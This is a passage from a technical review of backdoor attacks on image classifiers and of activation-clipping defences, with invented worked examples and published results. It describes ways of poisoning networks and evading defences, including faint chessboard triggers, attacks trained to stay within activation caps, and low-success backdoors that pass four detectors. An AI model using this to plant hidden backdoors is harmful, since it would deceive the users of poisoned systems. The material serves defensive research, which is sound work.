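| Attack success on faces from the network's original dataset | 91.6% | 47.4% |
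| Attack success on faces of other people | 100% | 99.7% |

The trigger that failed to activate its unit still worked on nearly all the strangers, so retraining must have created another route from the trigger to the target. But it worked on fewer than half of the people the network had learned to recognise, probably because a familiar face provides strong clean evidence for one class. The network usually has low confidence in any class for a stranger, so the trigger has much less evidence to overcome.

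Liu and colleagues also tried optimising the trigger for the target's output instead of an internal unit. The search started with everything outside the trigger region set to zero and raised the target's output to 0.987, apparently on a scale where 1 means certainty. But on real faces, this trigger worked only 18.7% of the time for people in the original dataset and 39.7% for others. A trigger optimised for an internal unit worked every time on both groups. Clean accuracy was 78% with either trigger.

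The researchers attribute the difference to retraining, since there are no layers after the output to retrain. The trigger could produce the target class almost by itself but usually failed to do so once the image contained a face, so a high score on an otherwise empty image is little evidence that a trigger will override clean features.

### Strengthening a learned backdoor

In the earliest of these interventions, Gu and colleagues took their poisoned traffic-sign network and multiplied the input weights of its trigger-only units by a factor $k$ to see whether a stronger response would make the backdoor more harmful.

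The researchers measured the effect after transfer learning, in which a user adapts an existing network to a new task. In this experiment, the user kept the convolutional layers of the American traffic-sign network and trained new final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. This kept the trigger-sensitive units but replaced the output weights that had connected them to the attacker's classes. The researchers therefore measured how much the trigger lowered accuracy, not how often it produced a particular class.

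| Factor $k$ | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on triggered signs | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 |
| 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 21.6 |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 |
| 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | 28.1 |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 |

In a network adapted from a clean original, the trigger lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points, from 72.7% to 70.2%. Most of the 13.3-point difference in the first row therefore comes from the backdoor rather than from the sticker hiding part of the sign. The only deliberate change between rows is the strength of the chosen units, so the growing difference is good evidence that their response causes the drop in accuracy.

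The trigger-specific effect levels off between factors of 50 and 100, where accuracy falls by about 3 points on both kinds of image. Accuracy on clean signs probably falls partly because the units were not completely inactive on them. If a unit's activation on a clean sign is 0.1 and its bias is zero, a factor of 100 raises the activation to 10. The new final layers also trained on these amplified activations, so part of the drop may come from what they learned.

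### Differences between built and poisoned networks

These constructions work, but poisoned training may produce a different design. Hong and colleagues calculated how sharply the loss curves when the weights change. The curvature was large and similar for clean and triggered images in poisoned networks, but in their handcrafted networks it was 1.5 to 100 times smaller for triggered images than for clean ones.

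Poisoning can also have side effects, such as unintended triggers or a general bias towards certain wrong classes. Hong and colleagues built backdoors with neither, so a trigger can override clean evidence without these side effects.

Poisoned networks also differ from one another. In the digit network of Gu and colleagues, some first-layer filters were dedicated to the trigger. Their traffic-sign network had no such filters. Gu and colleagues suggest that this network detects the trigger over several layers because signs, and the stickers on them, appear at many sizes and angles. Both arrangements differ from the many small responses that a faint chessboard produces, and from filters used for both the trigger and ordinary classes.

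A complete list of edited weights isn't enough to explain how a backdoor works. Wang, Lu and Li examined some of the edits to a language model and found plausible mechanisms in one editor's notes and in the locations of another's changes, but concluded that neither established what caused the model's predictions.

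## Capping activations to stop the override

In the invented classifier, capping the trigger unit's output at 2 turned the prediction from truck back to dog. A defender with a real network doesn't know which units respond to the trigger, so the usual approach, activation clipping, caps every unit in the chosen layers and leaves the weights unchanged.

Clipping is mainly a defence, but it can also test whether the override depends on high activations, which measuring activations alone can't establish. If the caps stop the trigger from working but barely change results on clean images, the override depended on activations above the caps.

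### What a cap can limit

Suppose that each penultimate feature $j$ can only take values between 0 and its cap $z_j$, and that its value on a clean image is $f_j(x)$. The trigger can raise it by at most $z_j - f_j(x)$ or lower it by at most $f_j(x)$. Writing $d = w_t - w_s$, the trigger contribution is at most

$$\sum_{j:\,d_j>0} d_j\,\big(z_j - f_j(x)\big) \;+\; \sum_{j:\,d_j<0} |d_j|\, f_j(x).$$

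Lowering the caps shrinks the sum on the left. The sum on the right is what the trigger gains by suppressing features that favour the source class, and an upper cap can't stop a feature from falling to zero.

Caps also work much better against a concentrated response than a diffuse one. In the invented network with 512 features, each feature's truck and dog weights differ by 0.1, and dog leads by 7 points. If every cap is 0.2 above its feature's clean value, a trigger that raises one feature by 76.8 contributes 0.02 points instead of 7.7. A trigger that shifts all 512 features by 0.15 still contributes 7.7, because no feature reaches its cap. If half the features favour truck, the caps would have to be within about 0.12 of the clean values to keep dog ahead. Caps that tight would also distort the activations of many clean images, because these features vary by about 0.5 between clean images.

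In *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*, Wang and colleagues argue from gradients instead. They assume that, on source-class images, clipping preserves the source class's logit and gradient but lowers the target's logit and flattens its slope. The steep slope that their version of the $2\tau$ bound requires may then disappear. However, if a clean image's activations stay below the caps, clipping doesn't change the network's logits or slopes near that image. The argument therefore requires caps that clip activations on clean images and lower the target's logit there, but the method is designed to keep every logit on clean images unchanged.

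### Three ways to use caps

The simplest method, MM-BM, comes from the paper that introduced the maximum-margin detector. Wang and colleagues give each unit its own cap, except that all units in a feature map share one. They look for the lowest caps that keep the network accurate on a small clean sample $D$:

$$\min_{Z}\ \sum_{l}\lVert z_l\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbf 1\big[\arg\max_c \bar g_c(x;Z) = y\big] \;\ge\; \pi .$$

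Here $z_l$ lists the caps in layer $l$, $Z$ is the full set of caps, $\bar g_c$ is the logit of class $c$ in the capped network, and $\pi$ is the required accuracy, such as 95%. In practice they start with very high caps and use gradient descent to minimise

$$\frac{1}{|D|K}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{c}\big[\bar g_c(x;Z) - g_c(x)\big]^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_l \lVert z_l\rVert_2 ,$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. The squared term keeps the logits on clean images close to their original values. This gives the procedure $K$ numbers to match per image instead of one label, so it can work with few images. Whenever accuracy on the sample is at least $\pi$, the procedure raises $\lambda$ to push the caps lower, and otherwise it reduces $\lambda$.

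For CIFAR-10, the researchers capped only the first, fifth and ninth convolutional layers. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) warns that a defender can't assume where in a network a backdoor activates, so capping a fixed set of layers might miss some attacks.

Despite its name, MM-BM doesn't limit any margin. A later method, MMAC, does. It keeps the squared term and replaces the penalty on the caps with a penalty on the largest margins that the capped network can produce:

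$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\ \max_{x_{jc}\in\mathcal X}\Big[\bar g_c(x_{jc};Z) - \max_{k\ne c}\bar g_k(x_{jc};Z)\Big].$$

For each class, Wang and colleagues run $J$ searches from random starting images and average the resulting margins. They alternate between searching for large margins with the caps fixed and adjusting the caps to reduce those margins. The penalty covers every class because the defender doesn't know which one is the target.

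MMDF runs the original and capped networks side by side. If the original network predicts class $c^*$, the method calculates how much that class's margin falls after clipping:

$$S(x) = \Big[g_{c^*}(x) - \max_{k\neq c^*} g_k(x)\Big] - \Big[\bar g_{c^*}(x) - \max_{k\neq c^*}\bar g_k(x)\Big].$$

It fits a normal distribution to $S$ on clean images and flags an image if a drop that large would occur in fewer than 0.5% of clean images. An unflagged image keeps the original prediction. For a flagged image, the defender can refuse to answer or use the capped network's highest-scoring class other than $c^*$.

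In the invented classifier, a trigger activation of 20 puts truck ahead of dog by 32 points. Capping the activation at 4 cuts that lead to 1 point, so with clipping alone the classifier still answers truck. But the cap lowers truck's lead by 31 points and leaves a clean dog picture's margin unchanged, so MMDF would flag the triggered image, rule out truck and answer dog.

### Results on CIFAR-10

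Wang and colleagues compared the three methods on ResNet-18 networks, using 50 clean images per class. In the cells for each trigger, the first number is the attack success rate and the second is the share of triggered images classified as their true class.

| Trigger | No caps | MM-BM | MMAC | MMDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-by-3-pixel patch | 99.4% / 0.6% | 1.5% / 86.5% | 2.2% / 83.6% | 0.1% / 86.0% |
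| Patch at 20% opacity | 95.1% / 4.7% | 3.5% / 86.9% | 4.0% / 85.2% | 1.2% / 86.9% |
| Clean-label patch | 94.1% / 5.7% | 1.8% / 85.8% | 1.7% / 85.8% | 0.0% / 86.8% |
| WaNet (slight warp) | 96.3% / 3.5% | 9.9% / 78.2% | 4.2% / 84.2% | 2.7% / 85.0% |
| IAD (pattern generated for each image) | 94.3% / 5.5% | 1.6% / 79.8% | 1.7% / 81.9% | 3.4% / 80.8% |
| Faint chessboard | 99.3% / 0.6% | 81.8% / 14.2% | 26.2% / 52.1% | 0.5% / 67.4% |
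| *Clean accuracy across the six attacks* | 88.7–91.6% | 86.1–89.1% | 86.2–89.0% | 86.8–90.0% |

For five of the six triggers, MM-BM cut attack success to below 10% and lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 5 points. In those networks, the override depended on activations that are mostly unnecessary for classifying clean images. The sixth trigger, the chessboard, was as successful as the patch before clipping, but it still worked on 82% of images afterwards.

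### Why the chessboard survives

The chessboard raises activations only slightly above their clean levels, so caps loose enough for clean images still allow it to work. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by also fitting caps to triggered images with the attacker's label, to estimate the activations the trigger needs to produce the target class. In the first layer of a network with a patch backdoor, triggered images needed much higher caps on some feature maps than clean images did. For the chessboard, the two sets of caps were much closer together. They conclude that the chessboard works by changing many units, each only moderately.

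With MMAC, the chessboard attack succeeded 26% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 36 points across networks. Because success rates can't fall below 0%, a spread that wide means the caps nearly stopped the attack in some networks and left much of it intact in others. Some networks may learn the same faint pattern in a more concentrated way than others.

Once MMDF flags an image, it rules out the target class, so the attack counts as a failure even if the target still leads in the capped network. For this reason, MMDF's 0.5% attack success rate on the chessboard trigger doesn't show that the caps stopped the attack. It does show that clipping disturbed the target's lead on nearly every triggered image. Activations above the caps therefore contributed to that lead, even where the target could win without them.

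The chessboard trigger also remained largely effective after clipping on other datasets. On GTSRB, MM-BM reduced the chessboard's success rate only from 99.8% to 78.2%, but reduced the rate for a patch at 20% opacity from 100% to 1.5%. The rate for a single brightened pixel fell from 99.2% to 26.8%, so even a very local trigger can sometimes work after clipping.

But faintness alone can't explain the failures. Wang and colleagues also trained five networks in which the chessboard worked on one source class and five in which it moved every class to the next one in the list. After MMAC, the single-class attack still had a success rate of 58%, again with a very wide spread. In the all-to-all networks, MMAC cut the attack's success rate from 89.6% to 2.4% and restored the true class for 85.7% of triggered images.

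The researchers don't discuss this difference. It may arise because an all-to-all network has to recognise a dog before it can give the attacker's answer for dogs, so the trigger can't push every image towards the same class. The trigger's effect has to combine with the class features, and clipping may disrupt that combination more easily. MMDF did worse than MMAC here, at 10.0%, because any triggered image it fails to flag keeps the attacker's label.

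### Recovery of the true class

A repair can stop an attack without restoring the correct answer, so the share of triggered images classified correctly is better evidence about the clean features than the attack success rate. With the patch trigger, MM-BM restored the true class for 86.5% of triggered images, close to the capped network's 89.1% accuracy on clean images. MM-BM didn't change the network's weights, so the network hadn't relearned the classes from the clean sample. The evidence for the true class must have survived the patch in a form the existing weights could use.

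Recovery after capping rules out irreversible damage to the clean evidence in most images, but it doesn't quite prove that the clean features reached the final layer while the trigger controlled the prediction. A trigger unit in an early layer could have suppressed them, in which case capping that unit would both weaken the attack and restore the features.

Under MM-BM, the gap between accuracy on clean and triggered images is larger when the trigger alters the whole picture. The network correctly classified 79.8% of images with IAD's trigger and 78.2% of those with WaNet's, compared with about 86% of clean images in both cases.

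MMDF kept almost all the images with the chessboard trigger out of the target class, but the network still assigned about a third of them to another wrong class. The images still contain enough evidence for better recovery, because I-BAU, which retrains the network to resist perturbations computed separately for each image, restored the true class for 84.6% of them. The chessboard therefore seems to disturb the ranking of the other classes as well as boosting the target. Upper caps would do little about this if the trigger lowers the features that support the true class.

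### Caps within the normal range

Cheng and colleagues instead fit caps by minimising the ordinary classification loss plus a penalty on the sum of the caps, while allowing clean accuracy to fall by about 2 points. Across 14 attacks on CIFAR-10, average attack success fell from 98.4% to 3.2%, and clean accuracy from 94.3% to 91.8%. They don't report how many triggered images regained their true class.

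They also tried a simple rule that sets each unit's cap the same number of standard deviations above that unit's mean activation on clean images. They tested it on DFST, a trigger that makes pictures look sunlit. Without caps, the trigger worked on 99.8% of images.

| Caps | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 standard deviations above the mean | about 20% | about 90% |
| 1.5 standard deviations above the mean | about 4% | about 40% |
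| Fitted separately to each unit | 4.0% | 91.6% |

A cap at 3.5 standard deviations removes only activations that are very unusual for clean images. This stopped most of the attack, but about a fifth of triggered images still produced the target class. Lowering all the caps together stopped most of these too, but it ruined the classifier. Fitted caps can cut into the normal range of the units that matter most to the trigger and leave the others alone. So when fitted caps stop an attack, some of the activations they removed may have been normal.

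After capping, the highest remaining success rate was 15.0%, down from 82.8%, for Adap-Blend, an attack that trains the network to keep triggered features close to clean ones. Cheng and colleagues also report that capping worked less well against two recent clean-label attacks, possibly because these barely change the distribution of activations.

### How many clean images the caps need

The number of clean images matters most for triggers whose responses lie close to the clean range. Cheng and colleagues repeated their tests with less clean data:

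| Clean images available | Average ASR over 14 attacks | ASR for a patch | ASR for Adap-Blend | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.0% | 1.1% | 18.4% | 91.9% |
| 2,500 | 3.2% | 0.8% | 15.0% | 91.8% |
| 500 | 5.9% | 1.6% | 47.6% | 89.4% |
| 50 | 8.4% | 2.6% | 58.6% | 87.6% |

With 50 images, or about five per class, the caps still stopped the patch but not Adap-Blend. A rough estimate of a unit's normal range is enough to remove a response far outside it. If the trigger's response barely leaves that range, a small error in the cap can determine whether the attack works.

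MM-BM shows a similar pattern. Ten clean images per class were enough for it to reduce three patch-based attacks to fairly low success rates. But the chessboard trigger still worked on over 99% of images when MM-BM had 20 clean images per class, and on 82% when it had 50 in the later experiments.

Wang and colleagues also list a chessboard success rate of about 54% with 500 images per class. It's unclear how much of that improvement comes from the extra images, because the figure may also reflect fine-pruning. The table labels these results as MM-BM with 500 images, but they are the only ones that fit the text's description of MM-BM followed by fine-pruning.

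### Clipping without a separate clean sample

Xu, Gu and Sakurai (2024), in *PAD-FT*, consider a defender who has the poisoned training set but no images known to be clean. Their method has three steps:

1. Calculate a loss for every training image that is designed to tolerate wrong labels, and keep the images with the lowest loss in each class, 2,500 in all.
2. Fit caps to these images with MM-BM's objective.
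3. Retrain only the final layer on the same images, and encourage it to give the same answer when an image is flipped or its brightness or contrast changes.

The selection could include poisoned images, because networks often fit them especially well. If one enters the sample, the squared term favors preserving its high target logit. As Xu and colleagues enlarged the sample, attack success first fell and then rose. They attribute the rise to more poisoned images entering the sample.

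Their experiments also provide an independent test of MM-BM. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack success rates were:

| Trigger | No defence | MM-BM | Caps from the selected images | Caps and a retrained final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 93.8% | 28.1% | 28.1% | 6.6% |
| Blended image | 99.8% | 29.1% | 28.5% | 6.6% |
| WaNet | 96.9% | 20.2% | 20.2% | 8.9% |

MM-BM worked as well with the selected images as with its usual clean sample. But the patch attack still succeeded far more often than in tests by MM-BM's developers, perhaps partly because more of the training data was poisoned. *MM-BD*'s patch attacks used 500 poisoned images, about 1% of the training set, and succeeded 2–3% of the time after MM-BM was applied. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the patch attack succeeded 10–13% of the time at a poisoning rate of 5% and 20–29% at 10%. More poisoned examples may help the network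 learn a response to the trigger that works within the normal range of activations. The comparison is only suggestive because the two groups also used different architectures and training settings.

On CIFAR-10, retraining the final layer removed most of the backdoor effect that remained after capping, as expected if the weaker response still relied on output weights that favour the target. On CIFAR-100, the caps alone kept attack success below 1%, and retraining mostly reduced accuracy. For the blended trigger at 10% poisoning, clean accuracy fell from 69.4% to 62.9% with caps and to 50.6% after retraining.

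### Bounded units and other architectures

Wang and colleagues argue that ReLU units help a trigger send large signals through the network because their outputs have no upper limit. But backdoors also work in networks with bounded units. Cheng and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with sigmoid units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, and with tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. A patch backdoor worked on at least 99.8% of images in both. Capping the activations reduced this to 5.3% and 6.0%, so the trigger mostly relied on activations that were high for their unit, even though none could exceed 1.

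Units that can take large negative values may also need a lower limit. Wang and colleagues replaced every ReLU with a LeakyReLU, which passes on a tenth of each negative value instead of zero. The patch then pushed some activations far down as well as far up. With both upper and lower limits, MMAC cut attack success from nearly 100% to 4.8% and restored the true class for 75.7% of triggered images.

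Units in spiking neural networks output only 0 or 1 at each moment, so there is no large output to cap, yet backdoors still work. In *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead limit each unit's total input from above and below, using an objective modelled on MM-BM's. For a trigger that changes with every input, this reduced the success rate on recordings of hand gestures from 100% to 8.4%. The rate fell to 2.8% when they used the limited network only for inputs that the original network had assigned to the suspected target class.

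Clipping has also worked on a vision transformer. Cheng and colleagues capped the outputs of its attention layers, which cut a patch attack's success rate from 100% to 5.8% and lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 percentage points.

### Attackers who anticipate the caps

When Wang and colleagues applied MM-BM to the networks they had trained to evade their own margin detector, attack success still fell to an average of 2.3%. The trigger evidently still depended on high activations even though the abnormal margin was gone.

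Evading the caps themselves was harder, at least with a patch trigger. Wang and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the defence and trained the network to keep triggered activations within the limits. As the attacker gave this goal more weight, attack success against MMAC rose, up to 53%. But the network's clean accuracy, before any clipping, fell from 90% to 78%, low enough to make a user suspicious. MMDF kept attack success below 6% throughout. By contrast, the chessboard trigger largely avoids MM-BM's caps with ordinary data poisoning and almost no loss of clean accuracy.

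### The effect on networks without a backdoor

A defender who doesn't know whether a network has a backdoor may cap a clean one. On clean CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 88.7% with MM-BM, 87.5% with MMAC and 89.0% with MMDF. MMDF lowers accuracy less than MMAC because it keeps the original network's prediction for most clean images. The accuracy loss varies widely between datasets. MMAC lowered accuracy by half a point on TinyImageNet and by nearly five points on GTSRB. Cheng and colleagues' caps lowered it by between 0.3 and 2.8 points on six combinations of dataset and architecture.

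Clipping can also improve a clean network trained on unbalanced data. For this, Wang and colleagues use MMOM, a version of MMAC that replaces the squared term with the ordinary classification loss on a small balanced sample, because preserving the original logits would preserve the bias. In one CIFAR-10 training set, the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. MMOM raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 73.4% to 81.0%, while MMAC lowered it to 72.6%. On a network trained five times as long, MMOM raised accuracy from 75.1% to 82.8%. MMOM made almost no difference to a network trained on balanced data.

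Most of this improvement came from refitting the caps to balanced data, not from limiting the maximum margin. With the margin penalty switched off, accuracy still reached 80.1%, compared with 80.8% at the best setting in the same test. High activations can therefore favour common classes in an ordinary network much as they favour the target class in a backdoored one, so a prediction that changes after clipping is not, on its own, evidence of a trigger.

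## Faded and incomplete triggers

Besides capping activations inside the network, an experimenter can weaken an override by fading the trigger or removing part of it, then see when the prediction changes back. On a single image, the prediction switches at one particular trigger strength, just as it switched from dog to truck at an activation of 3.5 in the invented classifier. That strength differs from image to image, so the attack success rate across a test set changes gradually as the trigger fades.

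### From single switches to a curve

As an illustration with invented numbers, let $s$ be the trigger's strength, from 0 (absent) to 1 (full), and suppose the trigger adds $12s$ points toward the target class on every image. If the source class leads the target by $L$ points, the prediction switches at $s = L/12$. This strength is 0.25 for a lead of 3 points, 0.58 for a lead of 7 and 0.92 for a lead of 11.

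If the leads follow a normal distribution with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2, the success rate at strength $s$ is the probability that the lead is smaller than the contribution:

$$\text{ASR}(s) = P(L < 12s) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{12s-7}{2}\right).$$

Now suppose the trigger works through a ReLU unit whose bias keeps its output at zero until the trigger's strength $s$ exceeds 0.4. If the trigger contributes $20\max(0,\, s-0.4)$ points, its contribution at full strength is still 12 points.

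| Trigger strength | ASR, proportional response | ASR, unit silent below 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.6% |
| 0.6 | 54% | 7% |
| 0.75 | 84% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 93% |
| 1 | 99% | 99% |

With the proportional response, success climbs from 10% to 90% between strengths of 0.37 and 0.80. With the silent unit, it does so between 0.62 and 0.88, a range 40% shorter. A steep curve doesn't prove that such a unit exists, because reducing the standard deviation of the leads from 2 to 1.2 would shorten the range by the same 40%, and so would some other responses that grow faster than the trigger's strength. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to track the logits of individual images as the trigger fades.

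The curve also depends on how success is defined. In the proportional model, requiring a probability above 0.85, as Chen and colleagues do, would lower the success rate at a strength of 0.75 from 84% to 56%.

Blended triggers add another complication, because raising the opacity $\alpha$ of a full-image pattern also fades the photograph. In a linear classifier without biases, if the target leads by $q$ points on the pattern alone, it wins the blend when

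$$\alpha q > (1-\alpha)L, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \alpha > \frac{L}{L+q}.$$

With $q = 28$, the trigger overrides a lead of 7 points at an opacity of 0.2, and a lead of 14 points at 0.33. Doubling the clean evidence therefore less than doubles the opacity the attacker needs.

### Fading the trigger on a trained network

The cleanest experiment trains one network and then varies only the test trigger. Chen and colleagues did this for face recognition, blending either a Hello Kitty picture or a pattern of random pixels over the whole face. These are some of their success rates:

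| Pattern | Training opacity | Poisoned images | ASR at 0.1 | ASR at 0.2 | ASR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.1 | 115 | 3.4% | 38.5% | 68.9% |
| Random | 0.1 | 1,154 | 44.9% | 95.6% | 100% |
| Random | 0.2 | 115 | 1.8% | 53.7% | 97.4% |
| Random | 0.2 | 1,154 | 14.2% | 93.2% | 100% |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 115 | 37.3% | 83.0% | – |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 1,154 | 94.0% | 99.9% | – |

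Success always rises with test opacity, as the illustrative model predicts, but the curve has a different shape. For the first row, a normal curve through the results at 0.1 and 0.2 would reach well over 99.9% at 0.5. The measured rate is 68.9%, so the attack failed on nearly a third of the faces even with a half-opaque pattern. Perhaps a minority of faces have much larger leads than a normal distribution allows, or the network's response levels off. The 0.85 rule may also reject some half-blended faces on which the target leads without much confidence.

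When Chen and colleagues gave the poisoned networks the pattern with no face behind it, the networks always predicted the target. This is the case of $\alpha = 1$, where no clean evidence remains. The result is weak evidence about intermediate opacities, because Liu and colleagues' trigger scored highly on an otherwise empty image but usually failed on real faces.

The random-pattern results also agree in direction with the theory of training strength, which predicts that the best training strength falls as the attacker adds poisoned examples. At a test opacity of 0.2, training at 0.2 worked better than training at 0.1 with 115 or 230 poisoned images, but worse with 577 or 1,154. However, two training opacities are too few to locate the best strength.

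*A4O* (2025) turns fading into a test for any kind of trigger. The test keeps the backdoored network fixed, divides the trigger's magnitude by successive whole numbers and measures the success rate each time. The success rate fell consistently as the magnitude decreased. However, the first step halves the magnitude. In the illustrative model, most of the decline happens within that step, from 99% to 31%, so the test could easily miss the exact shape of the curve.

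### Training a new network for each strength

To produce many published curves, researchers train a new network for each trigger strength and test it at that strength. These curves combine how well a network can learn a faint trigger with how much the learned trigger contributes, so they do not show how a finished network responds as its trigger fades.

Pang and colleagues compared eight attacks on CIFAR-10 this way, using 3-by-3-pixel triggers. Most success rates fell sharply once the trigger's opacity dropped below about 0.4. Two attacks were largely unaffected. One trains the network's internal features directly, and the other optimises the trigger and the network together. Both still worked every time at an opacity of 0.2, so a trigger can be faint without being weak if the attacker also shapes the response to it. (The paper's formula uses $\alpha$ for the trigger's weight, but its results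 treat a higher $\alpha$ as a fainter trigger. The opacities here follow the results.)

At that opacity, an ordinary patch backdoor worked on 72.4% of images, and the target's average probability on those images was 0.96. At a 72% success rate, the illustrative model would give an average of only about 0.83, because many of the successful images would only just have switched to the target. The balance between trigger and clean evidence must therefore vary more than it does in the model. Some of that variation could be between networks, because the figures are averages over ten networks.

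*Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware* (2020) reports an even more abrupt change. The researchers trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with triggers of different intensities, and found a drop in success so steep that they compared it to a phase transition. A threshold inside the network could explain this, but it could also be that each network either learns the trigger during training or doesn't.

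By contrast, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, found that fading the trigger barely reduced its success rate over the range they tested. They needed reliable backdoors to test attribution methods, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. With 10% of the training data poisoned, a watermark at an opacity of 0.1 worked on 99.3% of CIFAR-10 images and 99.2% of German traffic signs. On ImageNet, the faintest watermark they tried, at an opacity of 0.3, worked on 98.7% of images. Any opacity threshold for these networks is below the tested range.

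### Area and opacity are not interchangeable

In Pang and colleagues' tests, enlarging a faint trigger did little to compensate for its low opacity in most attacks. At an opacity of 0.2, going from 2-by-2 to 5-by-5 pixels raised most attacks' success by less than 10%, although the trigger's area grew more than sixfold.

In their tests on ten ImageNet classes, a 3-by-3 patch at full opacity worked on 90.0% of images, while a 7-by-7 patch at an opacity of 0.2 worked on only 11.4%, about what chance would give. The total change was roughly the same, equivalent to 9 fully replaced pixels for the first trigger and 9.8 for the second. The total is a poor guide here because the faint patch spreads its change more thinly. If both patches change every pixel they cover by the same amount at full opacity, the faint patch's vector is less than half as long as the other's, and in a linear model a shorter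 trigger needs larger weights to have the same effect.

Thresholds inside the network could widen the gap. A convolutional filter covers only a few pixels at a time. Enlarging a faint patch gives more filters a weak input, but none of them responds if that input is below their threshold. Raising the opacity strengthens the input to each filter. These experiments did not measure the filters, so this explanation is untested.

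Size matters more in some other settings. *Explainability Matters* (2021) tested black squares on chest X-rays and found that the attack generally became more successful as the squares grew from a single pixel to 4 by 4. Chen and colleagues found that purple sunglasses needed about a tenth as many poisoned images as black-framed glasses of the same size. They suggest that this is because the sunglasses cover more of the area around the eyes, but the two pairs also differ in colour and pattern. Abad and colleagues tested size, position, colour and poisoning rate on several architectures, noting that earlier research had not settled which of these matters most.

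### Weak triggers in training, full triggers in the attack

An attacker who wants poisoned images to pass inspection can use a faint trigger in the training data and a bolder one during the attack. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tested this for clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. Their trigger is a small black-and-white pattern. They add a fixed amount, the amplitude, to the image's pixels where the pattern is white and subtract it where the pattern is black. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so an amplitude of 255 gives the original pattern, while one of 16 is hard to see.

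The first tests used trigger amplitudes of 16, 32, 64 and 255, with "dog" as the target. The less visible triggers failed with 75 poisoned images, but all four amplitudes worked with 300. Between 16 and 64, each doubling of the amplitude raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, and raising it to 255 added little more.

Next, they trained networks for all ten target classes with the pattern in all four corners at an amplitude of 16, and tested them with the trigger at both 16 and full strength. Wherever the faint trigger worked on more than 20% of images, the full-strength trigger worked on essentially all images.

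In the illustrative model, this requires only a modest increase in the trigger's contribution. A 20% success rate corresponds to a contribution of 5.3 points. Doubling that contribution gives 96% success, and multiplying it by 2.5 gives 99.9%. The full pattern changes a mid-grey pixel about eight times as much as the faint one does. The network's response must therefore keep growing when the trigger is stronger than it was in training, but it could level off well before eight times its original size and still produce the same result.

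Making the trigger more opaque at test time helps less if the network barely learned the faint version during training. Chen and colleagues trained a network with 57 poisoned images containing large black-framed glasses at an opacity of 0.2, then attacked it with fully opaque glasses. Only 7.25% of the attacks succeeded.

### Whether the parts of a trigger add up

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) weakened the training trigger by fading it and leaving out parts of it. For Adap-Blend, one version of their attack, they cut a blended pattern into 16 pieces and added a random half of them to each poisoned image at an opacity of 0.15. To activate the backdoor after training, they used all 16 pieces at an opacity of 0.2.

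Qi and colleagues also left some triggered training images with their true labels. Training on these images penalises a network that lets the trigger outweigh everything else, so by themselves they would lower the attack's success rate. Qi and colleagues reason that the complete trigger can overcome this penalty because it provides stronger evidence than any partial trigger in the training set.

If every piece contributed in proportion to its opacity and the contributions simply added up, the complete trigger would be worth

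$$\frac{16\times 0.2}{8\times 0.15} \approx 2.7$$

times as much as a training trigger. Suppose, in the illustrative model, that the training trigger contributes 7 points, just enough to switch half the images. The complete trigger would then contribute nearly 19 points and win on practically every image. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, Adap-Blend actually succeeded 82.8% of the time before they capped any activations. That is high for a network trained to resist the trigger, but below what simple addition predicts. The true labels on some triggered images may have made the response depend more on the rest of the picture, or the pieces may add up only partially.

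Training on random halves of the trigger probably encourages the network to add up the contributions of the pieces, since no particular piece is always present. A network that always trains on the complete trigger can learn a stricter rule. For example, if four pieces each supply 1 unit of input to a ReLU with a bias of −3, the output is 1 for the complete trigger and 0 for any three pieces. With a bias of zero, removing one piece would only lower the output from 4 to 3.

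The attribution benchmark offers some evidence on incomplete triggers because it restores selected pixels of a triggered image to their clean values. On ImageNet, ISSBA's invisible noise was so fragile that restoring random pixels easily undid the attack, so Yang and colleagues left that combination out of their comparison. For the triggers they did compare, restoring the pixels an attribution method selected lowered the target class's score more effectively than it recovered the true class's score. An incomplete trigger may therefore stop producing the target class while still interfering with the correct answer.

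### Backdoors with a deliberately low success rate

An attacker can also keep the trigger at full strength and weaken the network's response to it. Riaz and Yu (2026) do this in *Low-ASR Backdoors* with a method they call reverse training. They take an ordinary backdoored network and continue training it on triggered images with their true labels. After each epoch they measure the attack's success rate, and stop once it falls below a chosen limit without reaching zero. Clean accuracy stays largely the same.

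All four detectors tested caught the original networks with patch and blended backdoors but passed the weakened ones. DeBackdoor searches for a trigger that sends images to the target class and scores the best one it finds. On CIFAR-10, this score was 0.91 for an ordinary backdoored network, 0.16 for a weakened one and 0.11 for a clean one. STRIP's blending test also failed, because the weakened networks' predictions varied about as much on triggered images as on clean ones.

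A trigger can have an effect even when its success rate is low. At a strength of 0.25 in the illustrative model, the trigger reduces the source class's lead by 3 points on every image, although it succeeds on only 2% of them. An attacker with a private copy of the network could test triggered photographs until one worked, after about 44 attempts on average, and submit only that one.

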